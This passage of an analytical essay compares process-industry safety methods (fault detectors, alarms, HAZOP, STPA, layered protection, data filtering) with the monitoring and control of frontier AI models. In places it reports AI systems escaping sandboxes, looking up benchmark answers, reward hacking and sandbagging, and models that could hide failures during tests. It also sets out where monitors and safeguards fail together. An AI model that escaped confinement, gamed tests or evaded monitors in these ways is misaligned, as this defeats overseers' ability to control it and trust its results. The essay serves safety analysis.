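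Researchers test such detectors on the Tennessee Eastman process, a computer model of a chemical plant published in 1993. They can train a detector on normal operation only, then introduce faults that were not in its training data. Ammar Khodja, Voisin and colleagues (2026) compared five detectors this way in *Comparative Performance of Machine Learning Architectures for Fault Detection and Diagnosis*. The table gives the share of readings that three of them classified correctly as normal or faulty.

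| Fault | Each sensor checked separately | Each sensor predicted from the others | Neural network that predicts the next readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor cooling water temperature | 87% | 99.7% | 99% |
| Condenser cooling water temperature | 41% | 99.7% | 29% |
| Temperature of one feed | 49% | 66% | 21% |
| One fault of unknown type | 42% | 69% | 23% |

The second method did best overall. It predicts each sensor's reading from the others and raises an alarm when the combined error is too large, so it can detect that two readings no longer fit together even if each looks normal by itself. Ammar Khodja and colleagues put its accuracy at 80% to 100% across most faults, but it scored between 65% and 70% on five of the 17 faults they list. Their results omit the three of the benchmark's 20 faults that researchers usually find hardest to detect.

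The same researchers also trained three programs on labelled examples of the faults, which identified the type of fault with 91% to 99% accuracy. Identifying a fault's type is a different task from detecting a fault, but the result suggests how useful examples are. However, such a program can only assign the fault types it was trained on, so it would label a new type of fault as one of the old ones.

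Normal operation can also change. *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection through Mass Repulsing Optimal Transport* (2025) notes that a detector trained in one operating mode of the Tennessee Eastman plant may not work in another. It also finds that some faulty samples look close to normal, because a fault takes time to have an effect. Ammar Khodja and colleagues hope to use their detectors in research plants, where staff keep changing the conditions on purpose. A detector there would have to distinguish those changes from faults.

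The choice of algorithm also matters, and research on chemical plants has been slow to adopt new ones. *Deep Anomaly Detection on Tennessee Eastman Process Data* (2023), which compares 27 detectors, points out that this research lagged behind while the best error rate on a standard image benchmark fell from 35% to 1% in four years.

A detector that reports only that something is unusual doesn't tell an operator what to do, so it doesn't meet the definition of an alarm by itself. Ammar Khodja and colleagues add a display of the sensors that contributed most to the warning. When they changed the temperature of the reactor's cooling water, the display highlighted the cooling water flow. If the display doesn't help, the plant needs a general response that is safe whatever the cause, such as stopping the feed and calling an engineer. Operators will follow this response only if false alarms are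 rare, since each one means lost production.

### One dangerous session in ten million

Ammar Khodja and colleagues set their detectors to raise an alarm when the error was more than three standard deviations above its average. They estimated that this would wrongly flag about 0.27% of normal readings. The simulated plant produces a reading every three minutes, or 480 a day, so the operator would get about 1.3 false alarms a day. A similar rate would produce far too many false alarms for a widely used AI model.

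As an illustration, take a model with 100 million sessions a day, ten of them truly dangerous, and a monitor that catches all ten.

| False-positive rate | False alarms a day | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 0.1% | 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.01% | 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 0.00015% (1.5 in a million) | 150 | 1 in 16 |

A monitor that wrongly flags only one in 1,000 harmless sessions therefore raises about 100,000 false alarms a day. At ten minutes each, reviewing them would take almost 700 people on duty at all times. The false-positive rate would have to be near 1.5 in a million to reduce this to about 150 a day, roughly the number a chemical plant expects one operator's desk to handle. A large company could afford more desks, but even 100 could handle only about 14,400 alarms a day, which allows a false-positive rate of 1.4 in 10,000.

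Raising the monitor's threshold reduces false alarms but also makes it miss more dangerous sessions. The developer can easily measure the drop in false alarms, because it has plenty of harmless sessions to test on, but the increase in misses is much harder to measure when nobody has a real example of a dangerous session.

Using several monitors in sequence can reduce false alarms. If a monitor that uses little compute flags 100,000 harmless sessions a day and a more careful one clears all but 0.15% of them, 150 remain. But the two may make the same mistakes. If both tend to flag legitimate security research, for example, the second might pass on 5% of the false alarms, or 5,000 a day. Each monitor also misses some real cases. Four monitors in sequence that each catch 90% of the real cases they receive together catch only about 66%, if their misses are independent.

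### What developers have published

OpenAI has published figures on how it monitors the coding agents its staff use. According to IT Brief UK, the monitoring system reviewed tens of millions of agent sessions over five months. It raised about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity, many of them caused by staff deliberately testing it, and no real session triggered the highest severity level.

That is about seven moderate alerts a day, or one for every 10,000 to 100,000 sessions, which a small team can handle. At the same rate, 100 million sessions a day would produce 1,000 to 10,000 alerts a day. The comparison is rough, because the public uses a model differently from OpenAI's programmers, and some of the alerts were about real misbehaviour.

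The system reviewed each session within 30 minutes of its end. Working back from the limit, as for the reactor, shows that an alarm with that delay can prevent only harm that takes longer than 30 minutes plus the time people need to respond. It may catch somebody who spends weeks planning an attack, but it would come too late to stop an agent that deletes a database in seconds. According to IT Brief UK, faster reviews could eventually let the monitor check actions before the agent takes them, which would make it more like a trip than an alarm.

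OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026) describes a newer system with four automated layers before humans respond. The first layer is a set of probes that read the model's internal activity. In the second, a model reviews what the agent did. In the third, an agent investigates, and the fourth is a further automated investigation.

Anthropic's constitutional classifiers already act like a trip, since they can block an answer without waiting for a person. If each of the 100 million sessions contained one request, the newer version's refusal rate of 0.05% would produce 50,000 wrongful refusals a day. A company can tolerate these refusals more easily than 50,000 alarms, because each one inconveniences one user and takes no reviewer's time.

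AI reviewers raise many false alarms even where misbehaviour is common. OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms* reports on a November 2026 study in which AI reviewers searched the logs of AI agents for reward hacking, where an agent earns a good score by cheating. The reviewers caught about 98% of the cases but raised three false alarms for every two real catches. If cheating were 100 times rarer, they would raise about 150 false alarms for each real catch. Frontier models are also becoming harder to monitor, so developers can't assume that a catch rate measured on one model will hold for the next.

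### Testing an alarm that has never sounded

OpenAI's monitor raised no alerts at the highest severity in five months. Either no event that serious happened, or the monitor missed one. A chemical plant alarm that hasn't sounded is just as ambiguous, so it needs proof tests, as a shutdown system does.

The test has to include the operator as well as the equipment. If the sensor works 99% of the time, the alarm reaches the operator 98% of the time and the operator responds correctly 90% of the time, the whole chain works about 87% of the time. Testing only the sensor would overstate this as 99%. IEC 62682 covers periodic alarm testing and refresher training separately, with stricter requirements for the most important alarms. Step Change in Safety's *Human Factors*, guidance from a British offshore industry group, recommends practising with infrequent and unusual alarms, and comparing the time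 operators need to detect, diagnose, plan and act with the time they have.

A drill can show that the alarm setting is wrong. In the example reactor, a technician could send the control system a false reading of 160°C and time the operators until they would have the temperature under control. If this takes 14 minutes instead of ten, the setting has to drop to 190 − 3 × 14 = 148°C. That is below the normal operating temperature, so the plant needs a trip. Operators who expect a drill will probably respond faster than they would to a real alarm at night, so an announced drill may underestimate the response time.

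Airport security software adds pictures of weapons to X-ray images of ordinary bags. This measures how many weapons the staff miss, and it also keeps them alert, because people searching for something very rare tend to overlook it. An AI developer can use a similar method by planting invented dangerous sessions among the real ones.

Planted cases need not add much work. If a developer adds five to the 150 ordinary alarms each day, reviewers have about 3% more to check and see 300 planted cases in 60 days. If they catch all 300, the rule of three puts their miss rate below 1% with 95% confidence. To test the monitor too, the developer has to plant the cases in the traffic it monitors, not in the reviewers' list of alarms.

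The 1% applies only to dangers like the planted ones. The study that OpenTools describes also tested whether AI reviewers could detect sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs worse than it can. They caught 71% to 81% of cases, but all the cases were artificial, and a model that was really sandbagging might do it less obviously. OpenAI tests its monitors on recorded incidents as well as simulated attacks. Recorded incidents are more realistic, but they include only what somebody has already noticed.

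If frequent tests mean that every serious alert reviewers have seen was planted, they may also assume that the first real one is a test. They should therefore carry out the full response, including suspending the agent, until somebody outside the team tells them that the case was planted. This also shows whether anyone on duty has the authority to suspend the agent and how long suspension takes, which a drill that stops when a reviewer clicks "dangerous" would not.

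Planted cases also provide no information about activity that the monitor never sees. monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026), in *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, propose that independent evaluators inside the company check, among other things, whether monitors cover every internal use of the model, whether they would detect an agent operating outside its developer's control, and whether the monitors themselves can be trusted. Developers often build monitors from their own models, which might share the faults they are supposed to detect. Rein and Kaufman (2026), in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, report that a three-week outside test, focused mainly on how much agent activity the system covered, found several new vulnerabilities. The results apply to the system as of 21 July 2026, and OpenAI was already changing it.

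## Which process-industry methods carry over to frontier models?

The chemical industry's methods work because engineers can measure the variables that matter and know the mechanism that leads to an explosion. They also work because the safeguards mostly fail for separate reasons, the plant changes slowly enough for people to repeat their studies, and the chemicals behave the same way whether or not anyone is watching.

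Frontier models lack most of these properties, but each method depends on only some of them. Whether a method carries over also depends on how people use the model. Dietterich writes that traditional safety engineering starts by defining the conditions of use, and that general-purpose AI has no such definition outside narrow applications. A company can define those conditions for a model it uses only to sort insurance claims, but not for the same model offered to the public for any purpose.

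### Hazard studies

A HAZOP team has to know what each part of a system should do. A team can state this for an agent's actions, but nobody can state it for the billions of numbers inside a model. *From nuclear safety to LLM security* (2025) lists HAZOP among the methods that builders of language-model systems could borrow, though published examples are hard to find. Part of a HAZOP study for an agent whose task is to delete temporary files from one folder might look like this.

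| Guide word | What the agent might do | Possible safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| No | Delete nothing and report success | A separate program that checks the folder |
| More | Delete files in other folders too | Permission to change only this folder |
| As well as | Delete the files and also change its own permissions | No access to the permission settings |
| Early | Delete files that another program still needs | A day's delay before files disappear for good |
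| Other than | Delete the backups | Backups under a separate account |

"As well as" also describes the unrequested posts that Claude Mythos Preview made after escaping its sandbox. The guide word could have led a team to ask what else the model might do once outside, but would not have predicted the posts.

Researchers have done more with system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which Leveson helped develop to fill gaps left by methods such as HAZOP. STPA looks for unsafe commands as well as broken parts. Analysts draw a diagram showing which people and programs give commands to which others. For each command, they ask what would happen if it never came, was the wrong command, came at the wrong time, or lasted too long or not long enough.

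Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, applied STPA to an AI company that does its own research with an agent it doesn't fully trust. Other researchers had already published a safety argument for this situation, and the analysis found causes of failure that the argument had not spelled out. Staff under pressure to finish a project might delay shutting down the agent. A command to reset the agent might fail unnoticed because nothing confirmed that it had worked. A human reviewer might wrongly approve the agent's work. Tests of the model alone would probably miss causes like these, which lie largely in the company and its software.

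Mylius's analysis doesn't measure how many hazards STPA finds or misses. It relied on the description of a company in a published argument that was only a sketch, and did not examine a real company. There is some evidence that the method takes little staff time. In a Google pilot study that Mylius cites, two engineers working part-time for five months found defects in an ordinary computing service. Google judged in hindsight that finding them earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents.

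Analysts must also agree on what they are trying to prevent. *From Silos to Systems* (2024) notes that engineers have traditionally used STPA where people agree about what is unsafe, as they do about aircraft crashes. People disagree, for example, about whether a model should explain how a virus became more infectious. This is less of a problem for catastrophes, which people more readily agree are unsafe.

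Nuclear engineers quantify hazards using probabilistic risk assessment. They break a plant into parts such as pumps, valves and breakers, and combine the failure rates of these parts. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues point out in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) that a neural network doesn't divide into parts like these. In their version, assessors start from a system's capabilities, its knowledge and what it can access, and trace how each could lead to harm. They then estimate the likelihood and severity of that harm in broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, and record the assumptions behind each estimate.

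The bands show uncertainty honestly, but they quickly become too wide. If an accident takes five steps, and assessors know the probability of each only to within a factor of ten, the estimate of the overall probability could be off by a factor of 100,000. Such an assessment may still help a company compare risks and find the assumptions that matter most, but it can rarely show that a risk is below a numerical limit.

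### What plays the part of temperature?

Leading AI developers have published safety frameworks that set capability thresholds, which resemble a plant's safe operating limits. If a model reaches a threshold, such as the ability to give a novice serious help with a biological weapon, the developer must add safeguards or pause the release.

A plant's limit applies to a variable that instruments can measure. For a frontier model, the main candidates for a limit are training compute, test scores and the harm itself. Developers know how much compute they used, but better methods can make a more capable model with the same amount. Test scores are closer to the danger, but as Jackson and colleagues argue, they measure what a model can do, not how likely or severe the harm would be, which also depends on attackers and defences. The harm itself matters most, but no instrument can measure it in advance.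 A California law, for instance, defines catastrophic risk in terms of events that cause more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage.

A capability test for a frontier model is more like the laboratory test that shows how much heat a mixture could release than like a thermometer in a running reactor. The laboratory test helps engineers decide how strong the safeguards must be, but it can't show that a runaway reaction has begun. A thermometer gives a new reading every second, and operators can bring the temperature down. Developers usually measure a model's capabilities before release, and the result doesn't change as users find new ways to use the model.

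The wording of the thresholds adds to the difficulty. Jackson and colleagues call most of them qualitative, giving "meaningful uplift" as an example. Two evaluators could read the same test results and disagree about whether a model had crossed such a threshold, while there is little room for disagreement about whether a gauge shows 190°C.

Developers have sometimes left a safety margin by adding safeguards before they were sure these were needed. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025) quotes two such decisions from 2025, Anthropic's on Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's on ChatGPT Agent.

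The European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI requires developers to include a safety margin when deciding whether a risk is acceptable. The margin has to allow for later gains in capability, errors in the assessment, and safeguards that fail or are bypassed. But the code doesn't specify how large the margin should be, whereas a plant engineer would calculate it.

Suppose a developer considers a model dangerous at 80% on some test. Scores rise by five points a month, new safeguards take four months to build, and the test may understate a model's ability by ten points. The same formula as for a storage tank then gives

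80 − 5 × 4 − 10 = 50

so the developer should start building the safeguards at a score of 50%.

This works only if scores rise steadily. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports how two models from Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, scored on a test of exploiting real software flaws. Kimi K3 solved 33.3% of the tasks, and its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, solved 81%. A developer with the settings above would have seen one score well below 50% and then one above the danger level, with nothing in between. Testing unfinished versions during training would give earlier warning, much as a gauge read every minute gives more warning than a daily inspection.

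### Limits on what an agent can do

No physical law limits what text a model can produce, but an agent's actions pass through other software that can block them. If the agent's account can read a database but not change it, the agent can't delete records through that account, even if it tries. This is a first-principles constraint, so we can know it holds without a record of past deletions.

A cap on an agent's spending resembles a limit on the reactants in a batch, which sets a maximum temperature however fast the reaction goes. If an agent can spend at most $200 a day and the company checks its accounts every three days, one faulty agent can waste at most $600 before somebody notices. But 10,000 copies of the agent may share the fault and together waste up to $6 million, so the company also needs a cap on total spending.

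A company can also require a person to approve actions that nobody can undo, such as a large payment or the deletion of a backup. This is practical only if such actions are rare. Suppose an agent takes 2,000 actions a day and each approval takes five minutes. If 1% of the actions need approval, reviewers spend less than two hours a day. If 20% do, reviewers spend 33 hours a day and will probably begin to approve requests without reading them.

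The limits are strongest when they list what an agent may do. A list of forbidden actions covers only the dangers somebody thought of. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested 174 rules that search an agent's proposed actions for dangerous patterns. The rules missed 13.4% of the dangerous actions overall, and 52.9% in a separate collection that included cloud services and other areas the rules did not target. By contrast, an agent with permission to change only one folder can't delete files elsewhere, even by a method nobody anticipated.

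Even good permissions leave a good deal uncovered:

- An answer that helps somebody make a weapon is only text, so it needs no special permission.
- Permitted actions can do harm together. An agent that may read customer records and send email can leak the records.
- A reviewer may approve an action without understanding what it will do.
- The software that enforces the limit may have a flaw.

The last gap grows as models improve. Constantin reports that Kimi K3 escaped from a test sandbox in August 2026 and looked up a benchmark's answers online. A model that is good at exploiting software flaws can also more easily break out of the software that confines it. Reactors don't have this problem, because the heat balance still holds for a more energetic mixture. Developers therefore have to test these limits against each new model, even though the limits haven't changed.

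### Leaving out dangerous material

A chemical plant is safer when it keeps less of a dangerous chemical on site. The closest equivalent for a language model is to remove dangerous material from its training data. This is especially attractive for open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Their developers can't recall a model after release, and can't rely on filters or monitors because a user can switch those off.

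O'Brien and colleagues tested the idea by training models with 6.9 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) from scratch. They first listed terms associated with dangerous biology. In the strictest version, they removed every document containing at least two of these terms, about 8% of the main training data. In a milder version, they used a trained classifier in the last part of training to keep some harmless documents that would otherwise have been removed. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

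The filtered models did much worse than an unfiltered model on questions about dangerous biology, but about as well on other subjects. The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by training the filtered models on up to 300 million tokens of relevant text, in 10,000 steps. The models resisted this well, whereas safeguards that developers add after the main training usually fail within a few dozen or a few hundred steps.

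The attack was still small, at about 1/1,800 the size of the original training, which used 550 billion tokens. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that running it for longer would cost an attacker little. They think obtaining good material would be harder, since the collection they used, together with its test questions, cost more than $200,000 to make.

The filtered models could also use dangerous information given to them, and they answered well when the researchers included the relevant scientific summary with each question. Adding a safeguard that disrupts a model's internal processing of dangerous topics prevented this. But no combination of safeguards withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the text. Similarly, keeping no chlorine on site protects a plant from a chlorine leak only as long as nobody brings chlorine in.

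These experiments used small models and multiple-choice questions about harmless stand-ins for dangerous knowledge. Moonshot tried filtering on a model near the frontier, and the effect was much weaker. Before releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro, it removed material related to cyberattacks from the training data. A version trained on the unfiltered data solved 90.5% of the hacking tasks, and the released version solved 81%. Filtering therefore doubled the failure rate, but it removed only about a sixth of the unfiltered version's gain over Kimi K3.

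The subject matter probably explains much of the difference. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for precise facts that appear in few documents. Dangerous biology includes many such facts, whereas finding a flaw in a program draws on ordinary programming skill, which a developer can't remove without ruining the product. A rival's open-weight model, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, scored 85.7% on Moonshot's test, so anyone who found the filtered model too weak could download it instead.

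Filtering seems even less suited to removing bad tendencies. O'Brien and colleagues cite two studies in which models trained without toxic text sometimes became easier to provoke into harmful behaviour, possibly because a model must be able to recognise such behaviour to avoid it. Leaving out stories of deceitful machines therefore might not make a model honest, even though leaving out dangerous biology may keep a novice from learning it from the model.

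### Safeguards that make the same mistakes

An AI developer may have a model that refuses dangerous requests, a classifier that checks its answers and a second model that reviews its actions. Multiplying their failure rates, as in a layer-of-protection analysis, gives a combined rate that is far too low if the safeguards tend to fail together, as two layers do when they rely on the same gauge.

Language models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% by chance. In a second set of 349 models, the figure was 42%, against 13% by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from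 different companies. A developer therefore can't count on a rival's best model to catch its own model's mistakes.

Yang measured the same problem in safeguards for agents, using 560 actions that the safeguards should have blocked. In each pair below, a dangerous action gets through only if both safeguards miss it.

| Pair of safeguards | Each alone misses | Both miss, if independent | Both miss, as measured |
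|---|---|---|---|
| Two language models | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| Fixed rules and a language model | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

If an agent attempted 1,000 such actions a year, multiplying the rates for the two language models would give an estimate of about 11 getting through, while the measured rate gives 52.

Yang converts such results into an equivalent number of independent safeguards,

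n = ln P / ln g

where P is the rate at which all the safeguards miss together and g is the geometric mean of their separate miss rates. For the two language models, ln 0.052 / ln 0.105 is 1.3, so adding the second was worth about a third of an independent safeguard. The fixed rules and the language model come to about 2.1, or two full safeguards.

The rules do better because they match patterns in text and use no language model, so they may catch an action that a model misses. A safeguard's individual accuracy was a poor guide to how much it added to the others. Yang tried an extra pack of rules that cut the rule set's misses by a fifth, but it caught nothing that would have got past three language models. A crude list of 50 patterns did catch a few such actions, even though it missed 86% of dangerous actions by itself.

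Some of the overlap between models may arise because certain actions are hard for any safeguard to recognise. Yang estimates that this explains between 32% and 62% of the overlap, depending on the method. The results come from fixed collections of actions, so they don't show how the safeguards would fare against somebody who knew the rules and wrote an action to avoid them. The rules missed most dangerous actions in the unfamiliar collection, so they are of little use there even if their failures are independent.

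Training methods may share weaknesses as well. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) compared seven safety techniques against seven conditions under which they might fail. These include a sudden jump in capabilities and a developer's unwillingness to make the sacrifices that safety requires. They tentatively conclude that many techniques share failure conditions, though with some variation. The analysis is theoretical, but it gives researchers a reason to prefer a mediocre technique that fails under different conditions over a slightly better version of an existing one.

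### When the model or its tools change

Plant operators can replace a part without a review if the new one meets the same specification. That exemption doesn't suit language models, because no specification describes a model well enough. Two versions with similar test scores may respond differently to the same unusual request, so a new version has to count as a change that needs review. What people need to retest depends on what the earlier evidence was about.

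| Change | Earlier evidence that may still hold | What to study again |
|---|---|---|
| New model, same tools | The list of permitted actions and spending caps | Capabilities, refusals, the monitors' catch rates, overlap between safeguards, and whether the model can break out of its limits |
| New tool, same model | Results for tasks that don't use the tool | The tool's possible actions, and capabilities when the model uses it |
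| New monitor, same model | Capabilities and permissions | Missed dangers, false alarms and overlap with other safeguards |
| New group of users | Capabilities | The mix of requests and any estimate of how often failures will occur |

Adding a tool to a model can undo a safeguard even if the safeguard itself hasn't changed. If a developer filters dangerous biology out of the training data and then gives the model a search engine, the model may find what the developer removed. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models could readily use such text. The harm may be limited, since a person could search for the same text, but the developer can no longer argue that the system lacks the information.

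A company that rents access to a model may not know when the model has changed. When Yang requested one version of Claude Opus, the service supplied a different version for 50 of 112 batches of questions. For 36 of those, the only sign was the model name in the record of each call. The switch interfered with one of the analysis rules Yang had set in advance. A company using the model as a safeguard could have relied on test results for a model that wasn't running. Companies can reduce this risk by requesting a fixed version, logging the name of the model that answers, and stopping when the name is unexpected.

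STPA can reduce the work of the reviews. Mylius describes a safety argument in which each claim traces back to a particular hazard, command and safeguard. When a tool changes, the team can use these links to find the claims that depend on it and review only those. This saves less work when the model changes, because most of the claims depend on the model. Developers release new versions so often that repeating all the tests may take up a large part of the time each model is in use.

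### Systems that push against their limits

People who favour borrowing from older industries argue that many of their methods don't depend on physics. Written procedures and outside inspection, for example, could help even if nobody found a good equivalent of temperature to measure in a model. Mylius found in 2025 that developers' safety frameworks mentioned workshops and expert discussions but no systematic way of finding hazards, and recommends that developers publish their methods. In an October 2026 opinion article, *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*, Bhardwaj urges AI companies to learn from how the nuclear industry regulated itself.

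The essay *Process Safety, Gorillas and AI* raises an objection from within process safety. It describes an AI controller for an oil refinery unit that has learned to maximise output without exceeding any equipment limit. The controller finds that running very close to the limits raises output by 1% or 2%, so it keeps the unit there. It breaks no rule, but a sticking valve or a small instrument error can now push the unit out of control.

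A layer-of-protection analysis shows how much an optimiser can raise the accident rate by running a plant close to its safety limit. Suppose an ordinary plant needs its safeguards once in ten years, and they all fail together one time in 10,000. An accident is then expected once in 100,000 years. If an optimiser runs the plant so close to the limit that the safeguards are needed every week, the expected time falls to about 190 years, even though each safeguard is as reliable as before. Tightening the limit helps, but the optimiser will then run close to the new one. Engineers would also have to penalise the controller each time it set off a safeguard.

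People push against limits too. T2 increased its batch size by a third after 41 batches, and Dietterich lists budget and staff cuts among the pressures that move organisations towards the edge of safety. An optimiser differs mainly in how quickly and thoroughly it searches, so limits are still useful, but the objection is a reason to use wider margins and count how often the safeguards act.

A model with aims of its own is a more serious problem. Wisakanto and colleagues note that an AI system may discover and exploit ways to fail that its designers never considered. Failure rates describe chance events, so they mean little when a model or person is searching for a way past the safeguards. Suppose one input in 10,000 gets past both of two safeguards. That input will rarely come up by chance, but a model or person who finds it can use it every time. A model that recognises tests can also wait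 until it is deployed before using it.

Even then, the analogy partly holds. Mylius's analysis treats the agent as untrusted from the start, and a read-only account stays read-only whatever the agent's goals, unless the agent finds a flaw or another account. Jackson and colleagues describe a proposal to seek firm guarantees against unacceptable outcomes and use probabilities for everything else. Permissions can supply some of those guarantees for an agent's actions but not for the text it produces, so a developer worried about weapons instructions still has to rely on filtered data, classifiers and refusals, all of which sometimes fail.

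### The methods compared

| Method | Condition | Does it hold for frontier models? |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard studies | People can say what each part should do | Partly: for tools, staff and commands, but not for the model's inner workings |
| Operating envelopes | A measurable variable shows how close the danger is | Partly: capability tests show how much harm is possible, but nothing gives a live reading |
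| First-principles limits on text | A known law rules out harmful outputs | Not at all |
| First-principles limits on actions | Every action passes through a control that the model can't get around | Partly: the limits are firm until a model finds a flaw, and they miss harmful combinations of permitted actions |
| Inherently safer design | The danger depends on material that developers can leave out | Partly: for specialised facts, but much less for hacking and probably not for bad tendencies |
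| Multiplying the failure rates of layers | The safeguards fail independently | Not at all for several language models; partly for fixed rules combined with one |
| Management of change | People know what has changed and have time to test it | Partly: developers know, but customers may not, and new versions arrive quickly |
| Alarms | False alarms are rare and somebody has time to act | Partly: for harm that develops slowly |
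| Rare-event estimation | The system behaves the same way in tests and in use | Partly: for failures that a model doesn't hide when it suspects a test |
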